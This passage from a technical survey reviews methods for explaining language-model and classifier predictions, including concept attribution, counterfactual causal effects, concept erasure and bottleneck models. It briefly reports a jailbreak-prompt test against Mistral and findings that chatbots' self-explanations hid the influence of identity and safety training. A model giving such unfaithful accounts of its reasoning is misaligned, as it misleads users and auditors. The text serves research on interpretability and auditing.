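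In the third test, the models judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers deleted each sentence's highest-scoring word and measured how much the predicted probability of the original sentiment changed. They summarize the result as a shift of 0.252, compared with 0.131 for random edits. In their detailed results, 0.252 is the figure for neutral replacement on Gemma, where TokenSHAP did better.

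| Model | Random word | TokenSHAP | ConceptX, deletion | ConceptX, neutral words | Word named by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.132 | 0.333 | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.417 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.417 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.133 | 0.348 | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.404 |

Amara and colleagues suggest that ConceptX performs worse than TokenSHAP on models that rely heavily on words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX never scores. They acknowledge this limitation and propose combining concept scores with word scores in future work.

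The last column points to a problem with the test. A separate classifier measured the shift in sentiment, so a method does well if it finds words that affect that classifier's output, whether or not they affected Gemma's or Mistral's. GPT-4o mini was asked to name the word most responsible for the sentiment, and its choices beat every attribution method by a wide margin. This is weak evidence about what drove the models' outputs. Amara and colleagues argue that such answers from a language model can be unfaithful, but their test could not detect this unfaithfulness.

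Another test of ConceptX used 1,113 prompts meant to trick Mistral into giving harmful answers. Deleting the word that ConceptX scored highest reduced the attacks' success rate from 46.3% to 24.2%, compared with 31.2% for TokenSHAP and 38.3% for a random word. Deleting the word that GPT-4o mini named reduced it slightly further, to 23.3%, and adding a reminder to behave responsibly reduced it to 22.3%. Part of the improvement may come from changing the question, since a request that no longer mentions a drug is easier to answer harmlessly.

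### Replacement words and similarity scores

Amara and colleagues replace words rather than delete them because deletion leaves broken sentences that a model may react to. But in their tests, deletion did better than neutral replacement on the harmful prompts and on three of the four models in the sentiment test.

One reason could be the quality of the neutral words. The researchers told GPT-4o mini not to use synonyms, but their appendix lists "silly" as a neutral replacement for "dumb" and "occurring" for "happening". If a review calls a story dumb and the altered version calls it silly, the response will hardly change, and "dumb" will get a low score however much it mattered. Amara and colleagues concede that neutrality is hard to define and offer antonyms as a more reproducible option that needs no language model. But replacing "rude" with "polite" tests what happens when a review says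 the opposite about the service, not when it leaves the rudeness out. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids choosing a replacement by keeping the word's position but treating the word as unknown, so that any token in the vocabulary could stand there.

Similarity scores can miss differences in meaning. A reply that offers a refund and one that refuses it may have similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words. Amara and colleagues repeated some tests with a larger embedding model, which made little difference. The sentiment shift for neutral replacement on Gemma fell from 0.252 to 0.237, and the success rate of attacks fell from 24.2% to 23.6%. This shows the results are fairly stable, but both models still compress a whole response into one list of numbers.

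Rezaee and colleagues decided against this kind of similarity when they adapted another method, partly because the compression loses local detail and partly because they didn't want to produce scores with the same kind of measure they later used to test them. The Alpaca test has this problem because it evaluates explanations by embedding similarity, which ConceptX also uses to compute its scores.

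### Rewriting one concept at a time

ConceptX's concepts are still single words, so in the lobster review it scores "excellent" and "lobster" separately and has no score for the food. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Attribution*, handle larger concepts with a framework called UnCLE. They observe that several popular word-level methods all create many altered versions of a text, run the model on each, and fit a simple explanation to the results. To get concept-level explanations, an analyst only has to alter concepts instead of words.

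UnCLE takes a list of concepts from an existing extraction method and represents each altered version as a row of ones and zeros. For the lobster review, the concepts might be praise for the food, praise for the decor and a complaint about service. Given the row (1, 0, 1), a language model writes a text with the first and third concepts but not the second, such as "The lobster was excellent, but our waiter was rude." The rest of each explanation method stays the same, so the kind of explanation depends on which method the analyst chooses.

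| Method | What it fits to the altered texts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | A linear formula | A score for each concept |
| Anchors | A rule | Concepts that are enough to keep the output the same |
| LORE | A decision tree | Concepts whose change would alter the output |

Liu and colleagues first checked whether the language model DeepSeek-V3 followed these instructions. They took 250 sentences from each of four data sets (two of news and other texts with labelled names, one of film reviews and one of fake news) and had the model write ten versions of each sentence. Between 94.7% and 98.1% of the versions contained the required concepts. For the film reviews and fake news, GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and checked the results.

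The check did not cover whether the rest of the text stayed the same. The prompt in the appendix is meant to produce a sentence similar to a given one, but its template has slots only for the data set and the concepts, not for that sentence. If Liu and colleagues used it as printed, the new texts could differ from the original in tone, length or subject, and the explanation would attribute the effects of those differences to the concepts.

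They then explained two text classifiers, BERT and DeepSeek-V3, and several image models. Anchors rules that referred to words applied to 3–5% of the altered texts, while rules that referred to concepts applied to 23–25%. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, they removed the most important items and measured how much the probability of the original output fell. Averaged over text and image models, using concepts increased this drop by 0.164 for LIME and 0.151 for Kernel SHAP.

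Another test measured how often an explanation correctly predicts whether an altered text will get the same output as the original. The table compares UnCLE with LACOAT, which groups hidden states, and with TBM, which predicts through a list of concepts. The last column combines all of UnCLE's forms of explanation.

| Classifier and data | LACOAT | TBM | Kernel SHAP with UnCLE | All UnCLE explanations |
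|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 73.4% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 92.6% |
| BERT, fake news | 75.2% | 81.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, film reviews | 65.8% | 78.3% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, fake news | 66.7% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 87.3% |

This comparison favors UnCLE, because the altered texts come from concept-level changes like those it learned from. Liu and colleagues also added a concept that was correlated with another on the list, and accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.9%. This small drop doesn't show that the individual scores are right, because an explanation can predict the output well while attributing it to the wrong one of two related concepts.

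The user study covered only images. Eighteen graduate students saw either concept-based rules from UnCLE or scores for image regions from an earlier method called EAC, and predicted whether a classifier's output would stay the same for altered images. When they predicted that it would, they were right 72.0% of the time with UnCLE and 63.9% with EAC. In a second task, when they predicted a change, they were right 97.0% of the time with UnCLE and 82.8% with EAC. Both methods used concepts, so the study compared rules with scores and did not test concepts against smaller units. Liu and colleagues also selected participants who followed an explanation even when it was counterintuitive, which ordinary users might not do.

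### Scoring whole sentences

UnCLE needs a language model to write up to 1,000 new texts for a single explanation. Rezaee and colleagues avoid this with a method called ESCI, which scores the sentences of a prompt. They collect 20,000 prompts and responses from the model and train a small network to recognise which prompt sentences and response sentences belong together. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that fit a chosen response sentence. The user can therefore get separate explanations for the apology and the thanks in a chatbot's reply without querying the chatbot again.

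For comparison, they adapted LIME to delete whole sentences, which took 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. They tested both methods on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts, with one fact per sentence. The model should be able to reproduce the chosen sentence from only the facts that a good explanation picks, and should do worse without them. The table gives the difference between these two results, scored first by a judge model that checks whether the new text implies the chosen sentence, then by cosine similarity.

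| Explanation | Llama-3.1-8B, implied | Gemma-2-9B, implied | Llama-3.1-8B, cosine | Gemma-2-9B, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME with sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| The model's own choice | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 |
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

LIME did better than ESCI throughout, so the savings come with some loss of accuracy. The ranking also depends on the measure. Matching words between the facts and the biography does worse than ESCI by the first measure but about ten times better by the second. A method such as ConceptX, which computes its scores from a single similarity measure, could be just as sensitive to the choice of measure.

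Sentences suit these biographies, where each fact has its own sentence, better than they suit the lobster review. ESCI also learns mainly from which sentences occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational rather than causal. It may therefore link a prompt sentence about the waiter to an apology even if the chatbot apologises in every reply.

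## Measuring a concept's causal effect with counterfactual texts

A restaurant owner who wants to find out whether rude staff lowered a model's predicted rating would need to know what the model would have predicted if the staff had been friendly. A counterfactual text describes the same visit with one concept changed, along with whatever depends on that concept. The difference between the model's outputs on the original and counterfactual texts is the causal effect of the change.

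### Individual and average effects

Let $f(x)$ be a model's output on text $x$, and suppose that concept $C$ changes from $c$ to $c'$. The individual causal concept effect is

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\ \varepsilon\bigr] - f(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that shaped the text, such as the writer's style. The average causal concept effect is

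$$\mathrm{CaCE}(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(C = c')\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(C = c)\bigr].$$

The expression $do(C = c')$ means setting the concept to $c'$, not selecting texts in which it already has that value. Nobody can observe the same visit twice, so researchers estimate both effects by subtracting the output on the original text from the output on a changed version.

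In this made-up example, a classifier rates three reviews that mention a rude waiter, then versions in which the waiter is friendly.

| Review | Rude waiter | Friendly waiter | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster review | 3.6 | 4.5 | +0.9 |
| Review 2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | +0.4 |
| Review 3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | +0.8 |

The average effect of this particular change is 0.7 stars. Other changes can have different effects. Editing the lobster review to leave out the waiter, for example, might raise the rating by 0.6 instead of 0.9. Each CEBaB concept has three possible values, so there are six changes per concept and 24 in all. Unlike Shapley values, these effects don't have to add up to the model's output.

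### Confounders and mediators

A fair comparison would change the service described in a review and hold the noise fixed. Comparing real reviews that praise the service with real reviews that complain about it would be easier, but the result could be wrong if rude waiters and loud rooms tend to go together, as they might on crowded evenings. Crowding is then a confounder because it influences both the concept under study, service, and other things that affect the output, such as noise.

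Holding everything else fixed can also be a mistake. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who writes to a doctor about a severe cough and a sore throat. A severe cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator, meaning that part of the cough's effect passes through it. The total effect of the cough on a predicted diagnosis includes the change in the throat, but an analyst who wants only the direct effect has to keep the sore throat in the text. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to decide which concepts influence which others, usually by drawing a causal graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

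Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations, order-faithfulness: if an explanation ranks one change above another, the higher-ranked change should have the larger true effect. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard on average. They also show that for any method that relies only on patterns in observed data, a hidden confounder could reverse the order undetected. The first result assumes that an approximate counterfactual leads, on average, to the same prediction as the true one, so the guarantee does not cover rewritten texts that are wrong in a consistent way.

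### Reviews rewritten by people

CEBaB, a 2022 collection of restaurant reviews, was the first large set of human-written counterfactuals for testing concept-based explanations. Abraham and colleagues took reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers 25 cents per edit. Each worker received a review, a concept and a goal, such as making the review's opinion of the service positive or removing any opinion of it, and tried to leave the rest of the described experience unchanged. Among edits where a majority of annotators agreed on a label, that label matched the goal 99% of the time.

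The edits make it possible to compare a concept's effect on people's ratings with its effect on a BERT classifier's predictions. The table shows the average rise in each, in stars, when a concept changes from negative to positive.

| Concept | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. The effects are in the same order, but service affects BERT's predictions more than it affects people's ratings, by almost half a star. An owner who relied on BERT's predictions might spend too much on training waiters.

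They then used the edits to test six published explanation methods, including adapted versions of TCAV and ConceptSHAP. Each method had to predict how an edit would change BERT's output, and a simple baseline did best overall. To estimate the effect of a friendlier waiter on the lobster review, the baseline randomly picks a real review that praises the food, ambiance and service and doesn't mention noise, such as "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The estimate is the difference between BERT's outputs for the two reviews. Only two of the six methods reached the best score on any of the three measures.

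The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which used the concept's new value, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP produced the same estimate whether the service became positive or unknown. This explains part of their poor results, but an owner would also want to know the difference between those two changes.

Human edits can also go wrong. One randomly sampled pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The pair counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, but the edit reverses the opinion of the whole visit and raises the rating from one star to five.

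### Rewriting by language models and matching with real texts

Paying people to rewrite every text is too expensive for routine use. Gat and colleagues tested two cheaper options. In the first, a language model rewrites the text, with a prompt that names the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed. In the second, called matching, a program searches a collection of real texts in which the concept has the new value and picks the one most similar to the original.

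They measured errors with three distances from CEBaB. Let $t$ be the true effect, with one number for each possible rating, and let $m$ be the estimate. The average of the three distances is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\lVert t-m\rVert + 1-\frac{t\cdot m}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert} + \bigl|\,\lVert t\rVert-\lVert m\rVert\,\bigr|\right).$$

The first term measures the overall difference, the second the difference in direction and the third the difference in size. For instance, if a friendlier waiter changes the probabilities of a bad, middling and good rating by −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, and the estimated changes are −0.2, 0 and +0.2, the error is 0.17.

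The table gives average errors for five models that predicted the star ratings of CEBaB reviews. The human edits served as the true counterfactuals. Each estimate was based on one rewritten or matched text, or on the average over ten.

| Source of the comparison text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
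| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the researchers' own encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts did much better than matches. For the best matching method, Gat and colleagues trained an encoder (a model that turns a text into a list of numbers) to place each review close to ChatGPT's counterfactuals of it and far from versions in which the wrong concept had changed. The method's error fell to 0.09 when they added the human-written counterfactuals to the collection, so it could find a good match if there was one. A collection of ordinary reviews rarely contains one. Matching is still up to 1,000 times faster than generating a text, which matters when there are millions of predictions to explain.

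### Erasing a concept from hidden states

A third approach removes the concept from the model's hidden states instead of editing the text. CausaLM, an early version published by Feder and colleagues in 2021, trains a new copy of a language model whose hidden states no longer show whether the concept is present but still preserve information about a confounder. The estimated effect is the difference between the original prediction and the prediction of a classifier built on this copy. But the second classifier is a different model, so some of the difference may come from the extra training. CausaLM was one of the methods that did worse than the baseline on CEBaB. Abraham and colleagues suspect that staying close to the original model helps, since a method that erased directions from the original model's hidden states did better.

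*LEACE* (2023) presents a more exact way to erase directions, called least-squares concept erasure. It guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the concept afterwards, and it changes the hidden states as little as possible. The guarantee rests on a simple fact. A linear classifier can't do better than giving everyone the same answer if, and only if, the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. The formula is

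$$r(a) = a - W^{+} P\, W\,(a - \bar{a}),$$

where $a$ is a hidden state and $\bar{a}$ is the average over all texts. The matrix $W$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that are correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

The made-up hidden states from the TCAV example show what erasure does. Random reviews had an average of (1, 1) and complaints about service had an average of (4, 5), with both groups spread evenly. If the groups are equally large, the overall average is (2.5, 3), and erasure moves both group averages to that point. The logit for "negative review" was $a_1a_2 - 2a_2$. For the average complaint, it falls from 10 to 1.5. For the average random review, it rises from −1 to 1.5, because erasure leaves both reviews with an average amount of the concept rather than none. The method therefore doesn't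 quite show what the model would predict without a complaint.

Another weakness is that the rest of a language model isn't linear and may still detect the concept. *LEACE* therefore proposes erasing it at every layer in turn. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes the guarantee for all texts together from a stricter one that holds within each class of the task. For example, complaints could shift the hidden states one way among positive reviews and the opposite way among negative ones. The overall averages with and without complaints would be equal, but a model that also used the review's sentiment could still detect the complaint.

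### LIBERTy's simulated causes

Since people edit imperfectly, the human-written texts in CEBaB are only approximate counterfactuals. In LIBERTy (January 2026), Toker and colleagues instead simulate the process that produces each text, so that they know exactly what a change to one concept should affect. For each task, they write a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine every concept from its causes and a random number. One equation in the model for job applications is

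$$\text{education} = \mathrm{round}\bigl(0.4\,(\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where each value is a code number and the result stays between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). Suppose that the random number $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the applicant is a Hispanic (1) woman (0) aged 33 to 44 (1). The sum is 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If her gender changes to male (1) and $\varepsilon$ stays the same, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The counterfactual applicant is therefore a man with a master's degree, and the other equations update whatever depends on education.

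GPT-4o then turns the values into text, using a template, such as the outline of a real personal statement, and a persona with a few facts about the writer. It writes the counterfactual from the same template and persona with the new values. GPT-4o always picks the most likely next token, so the wording doesn't vary by chance between runs.

| Task | Text | Possible outputs | Concepts | Test pairs |
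|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | None, verbal, physical | 7, such as gender and department | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis, influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire, recommended | 8, such as race and education | 998 |

Toker and colleagues used the texts, which average more than 300 words, to explain five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on each task, and prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without training them.

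They scored explanations in two ways. Error distance is the average of the three distances described above, so lower is better. For order-faithfulness, they took two changes to the same text and checked, for each possible output, whether the explanation ranked their effects correctly. Suppose that a friendlier waiter raises the probability of five stars by 0.3 and a quieter room raises it by 0.1. An explanation that gives them 9 points and 2 points ranks them correctly, whatever scale the points are on. A perfect order-faithfulness score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

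| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals generated by Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
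| Erasure with LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because Toker and colleagues used LEACE only for disease detection, where a symptom can be absent, and only on the three models they had trained. On the same task and models, generated counterfactuals have an average error of 0.59 and an average ordering score of 0.47, so erasure has a somewhat larger error but orders the effects about equally well. The best matching method does much better than both, with averages of 0.29 and 0.79.

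That method also has an advantage on some of the models. Its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, and the method does best at explaining DeBERTa-v3, with scores of 0.16 and 0.88. On GPT-4o it scores 0.48 and 0.70, only slightly better than the general sentence encoder at 0.53 and 0.67. Results for other large commercial models are likely to be closer to the GPT-4o scores.

For global explanations, Toker and colleagues ranked concepts by their average effects. Task-trained matching again did best, putting 78% to 88% of pairs in the right order, depending on the task. ConceptSHAP ordered 33% to 45% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's CV screening, but matching put age in the top three instead of race, and generated counterfactuals put socioeconomic status there. An auditor using either method to find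 the main influences would have overlooked race.

### Why the ranking differs from CEBaB's

On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals had about half the error of matched texts, but on LIBERTy every matching method did better than generation. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts. People and language models both make small edits to the original, so a test against human edits partly measures how well a model imitates human editing. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education. A language model that edits the applicant's statement isn't given the equations that govern these changes, so it may get them wrong. A matched text comes from the same simulated process as the original, so it tends to have the right combinations of concepts.

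This explanation fits CV screening better than disease detection. In the disease simulation, only two of the seven symptoms affect another symptom, so editing the one symptom should usually be enough. But generated counterfactuals did worst on that task, with scores of 0.67 and 0.36. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o rewrites the whole text when it writes a counterfactual. In a published example, the only intended change is that the patient no longer feels weak, but the new version also adds a sentence about finding fulfilment at work. The reference effect therefore includes the model's response to incidental changes that a careful edit would avoid.

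For Llama-3.1 on disease detection, generated counterfactuals had an order-faithfulness of 0.10, far below chance. Part of this low score may come from the measure itself. Many edits may have left Llama's output unchanged, which would make their estimated effects zero. Two estimates of zero have no order, so they would count as wrong whenever the true effects differ.

The choice of prompt doesn't explain the gap. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on CV screening and used the one they described as best, which lists confounders and mediators separately. In their results, a different prompt did slightly better (0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.54). They call this prompt "Fix All", although in it they tell the model that other concepts may need adjusting. Even this prompt does much worse than matching.

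Results on matching also conflict. An encoder trained to predict the outcome was the best matcher on LIBERTy, but it was no better than a random choice on CEBaB when Gat and colleagues used a single match. This difference remains unexplained. On CEBaB, such an encoder might select reviews with the same star rating as the original, which would hide the effect that the match is supposed to reveal, but the same could happen with LIBERTy's outcomes. Analysts can't assume that either ranking will apply to a new kind of text.

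The use of synthetic text also limits the results. Thirteen annotators checked samples and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. If a value is missing from the text, changing the intended value may have little effect on any model. The prompt for personal statements also requires GPT-4o to mention every concept explicitly, including race, which real applicants usually leave out. Toker and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't need to match the real world, because a faithful explanation only has to describe the model. This is a good defence of LIBERTy as a test of methods, but it gives less support for using LIBERTy to predict how a model would treat real applications, in which a name or a school might only hint at a person's background.

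### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also use LIBERTy to measure how sensitive each model is to a concept. For each text and concept change, they add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all outputs, which gives a score between 0 and 2, and then average the scores. They conclude that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be, but GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested.

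| Concept and task | DeBERTa-v3 | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, violence | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Gender, violence | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Age, violence | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Race, CV | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Gender, CV | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
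| Age, CV | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

The claim holds for GPT-4o in five of the six rows, where its score is well below the simulated effect. The exception is race in the violence task, where GPT-4o's score is the highest of the five models and exceeds the simulated effect by half.

All the scores measure total effects, so even the exception doesn't show that GPT-4o reacts to race itself. In the simulation, race influences a nurse's department, so many of the texts with a different race will also have a different department, and GPT-4o reacts more strongly to department (1.203) than to anything else in this task. The low scores are ambiguous for the same reason, because changing the gender on a CV can also change the education. To find out whether a model discriminates directly by race or gender, researchers would have to change that concept while holding mediators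 such as department and education fixed.

It is also uncertain whether developers trained the sensitivity away. In CV screening, GPT-4o has low scores for certificates (0.227) and volunteering (0.251), concepts that no developer would have a reason to suppress. In the violence task, Llama-3.1 scores between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, so it barely responds to any of them. Neither model was trained on the simulated data, so there was no reason to expect their reactions to match it.

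### Concepts that a model's own explanations leave out

Researchers can also use causal effects to check a chatbot's explanations of its own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits, skills and age, but never gender.

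To measure such gaps, they calculate two numbers for each concept $C$ in a question $x$. The causal effect compares the model's answers before and after a change:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \operatorname*{mean}_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. In the nursing example, the probabilities for the two candidates change from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%, so the divergence for gender is about 0.42. The second number is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered, which is 0 for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

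A second language model lists the concepts, rewrites the questions and decides which concepts an explanation treats as influential. Asking each question often enough to get precise estimates would be expensive, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions, assuming that related concepts have effects of similar size.

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, they found explanations that hid the influence of a person's identity, as earlier work had. They also found explanations that hid the influence of the models' safety measures, which nobody had reported before. On medical questions, the models' explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers. This detail is more useful than a single score, because a clinic that knows which evidence a model's explanations misrepresent can check that evidence separately.

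The method relies on rewritten questions, which did poorly on LIBERTy. The objection about education changing along with gender is weaker here, because Matton and colleagues want to change one concept and keep the others fixed. But they assume this is always possible, and it may not be for a cough and a sore throat. An error by the second model could also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Their general conclusion still agrees with Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), who used a different kind of test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checking whether a model's answers are consistent with its explanations. Madsen and colleagues found that faithfulness depends on the model, task and type of explanation, and they advise against trusting such explanations in general.

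### Causal graphs of a model's own reasoning

The causal graphs discussed so far describe how concepts shape a text. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to draw a graph of how concepts affect one another as a model goes from the text to its prediction. An arrow from "headache" to "light sensitivity" would mean that detecting a headache affects how the model interprets the patient's remarks about light.

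The model under study supplies all the data. It first classifies a set of texts, then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. For each text, it marks which classes each concept supports, so a headache might count as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis. The original texts cover only some combinations of concepts, so the model also rewrites them in long chains. Each rewrite tries to add or remove the link between one concept and one class. The procedure keeps the new text only if the rewrite succeeds and changes at most one or two other concepts. Finally, a causal discovery algorithm infers the arrows of the causal graph from patterns in the enlarged data.

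Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. On LIBERTy's disease texts, all three models produced concepts that matched the symptoms in the simulation, but their graphs connected those concepts differently. On film reviews, the concepts also differed between models. Two models with similar accuracy may therefore need separate explanations.

There is no correct graph to compare the results with, so the researchers tested how well the concepts with arrows into the prediction could predict it. Accuracy using these concepts was 63–67% on the disease texts, compared with an average of 56–61% for other sets of concepts. On film reviews, the figures were 80–84% and 75–78%. The comparison leaves out every set that contains all of the chosen concepts. It also includes many smaller sets, which provide less information, so part of the advantage may come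 from the number of concepts rather than from which ones have arrows.

Prediction is also a weak test of cause, as the example of ice cream and sunburn showed. A stronger test would change one concept in new texts and check whether the graph correctly forecasts which other concepts and predictions change. The model being explained also labels the concepts, writes the counterfactuals and judges whether they succeeded, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes could carry through to the graph. They suggest having people or other models check the labels and the rewritten texts.

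## Text classifiers that predict through concepts

Ordinary training doesn't require a classifier to use the concepts that people later look for in it. A concept bottleneck model must use them because it scores a text on a list of concepts and computes the label from those scores alone. People can therefore explain the label by reporting the calculation instead of reconstructing it afterwards. The idea is older than today's neural networks, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed a simple way to build it into them.

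### From text to concepts to label

The first part of the model, $g$, turns a text $x$ into one score per concept. The second part, $f$, turns the scores into a prediction, $f(g(x))$. Each training text needs a correct output $y$ and a correct value $c_j$ for every concept, and training minimises

$$\sum_{x}\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x)),\,y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\bigl(g_j(x),\,c_j\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The loss $L_Y$ grows when the predicted rating is wrong, and $L_C$ grows when a concept score is wrong. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss. If it is close to zero, training produces an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer whose values need not correspond to any concept.

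Joint training minimises both losses at once. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts first, and $f$ then learns to predict the label from $g$'s scores. In independent training, $f$ learns from the correct concept values, but in use it receives $g$'s imperfect scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to be less accurate because of this mismatch.

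Koh and colleagues tested all three on images. The bottlenecks graded arthritis from knee x-rays slightly better than an ordinary network did. For telling 200 bird species apart by 112 attributes, such as wing colour, the ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint bottleneck 19.9% and the other two about 24%. The researchers also used a linear probe to read the attributes from an ordinary network. It got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks. This supports Guide Labs' objection that ordinary training doesn't make a model's variables match human ideas.

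### Weight times score

If $f$ is linear, a prediction is a constant plus the sum of each concept's score multiplied by its weight. The table shows a made-up calculation for the lobster review, with scores from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and a constant of 3.0 stars.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| service | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.81 |
| ambiance | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.48 |
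| noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.03 |

The contributions add up to 0.6, so the prediction is 3.6 stars with no residual. The weights are the same for every review, so they are also a global explanation. But the table doesn't explain the scores. The network that produces them is as opaque as any other, and a reader has to trust that −0.9 for service reflects the rude waiter. The noise score is suspicious because nothing in the review is about noise.

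### Where the concepts and their labels come from

Labelling every concept in every training text is expensive, so most versions for text replace some or all of the human work with a language model. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Bo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, C3M, that replaces only some of it. C3M starts with concepts that people have defined and labelled, including the four in CEBaB, and adds others suggested by ChatGPT. For film reviews, the researchers gave ChatGPT four concepts, such as acting and storyline, and asked what else matters in judging a film. Its suggestions included the soundtrack. ChatGPT also labels each concept in further reviews as positive, negative or unknown, using one human-labelled example of each.

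C3M trains on blends of two reviews so that a single wrong label from ChatGPT has less influence. It takes a weighted average of their hidden states, concept labels and ratings. In a made-up example, an 80:20 blend of a review that praises the food (1) and one that criticises it (−1) has a food label of 0.6. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa for CEBaB's restaurant reviews.

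| Classifier | Ratings, human labels only | Concepts, human labels only | Ratings, ChatGPT's labels added | Concepts, ChatGPT's labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | – | 73.1% | – |
| Bottleneck | 71.0% | 96.1% | 69.9% | 91.5% |
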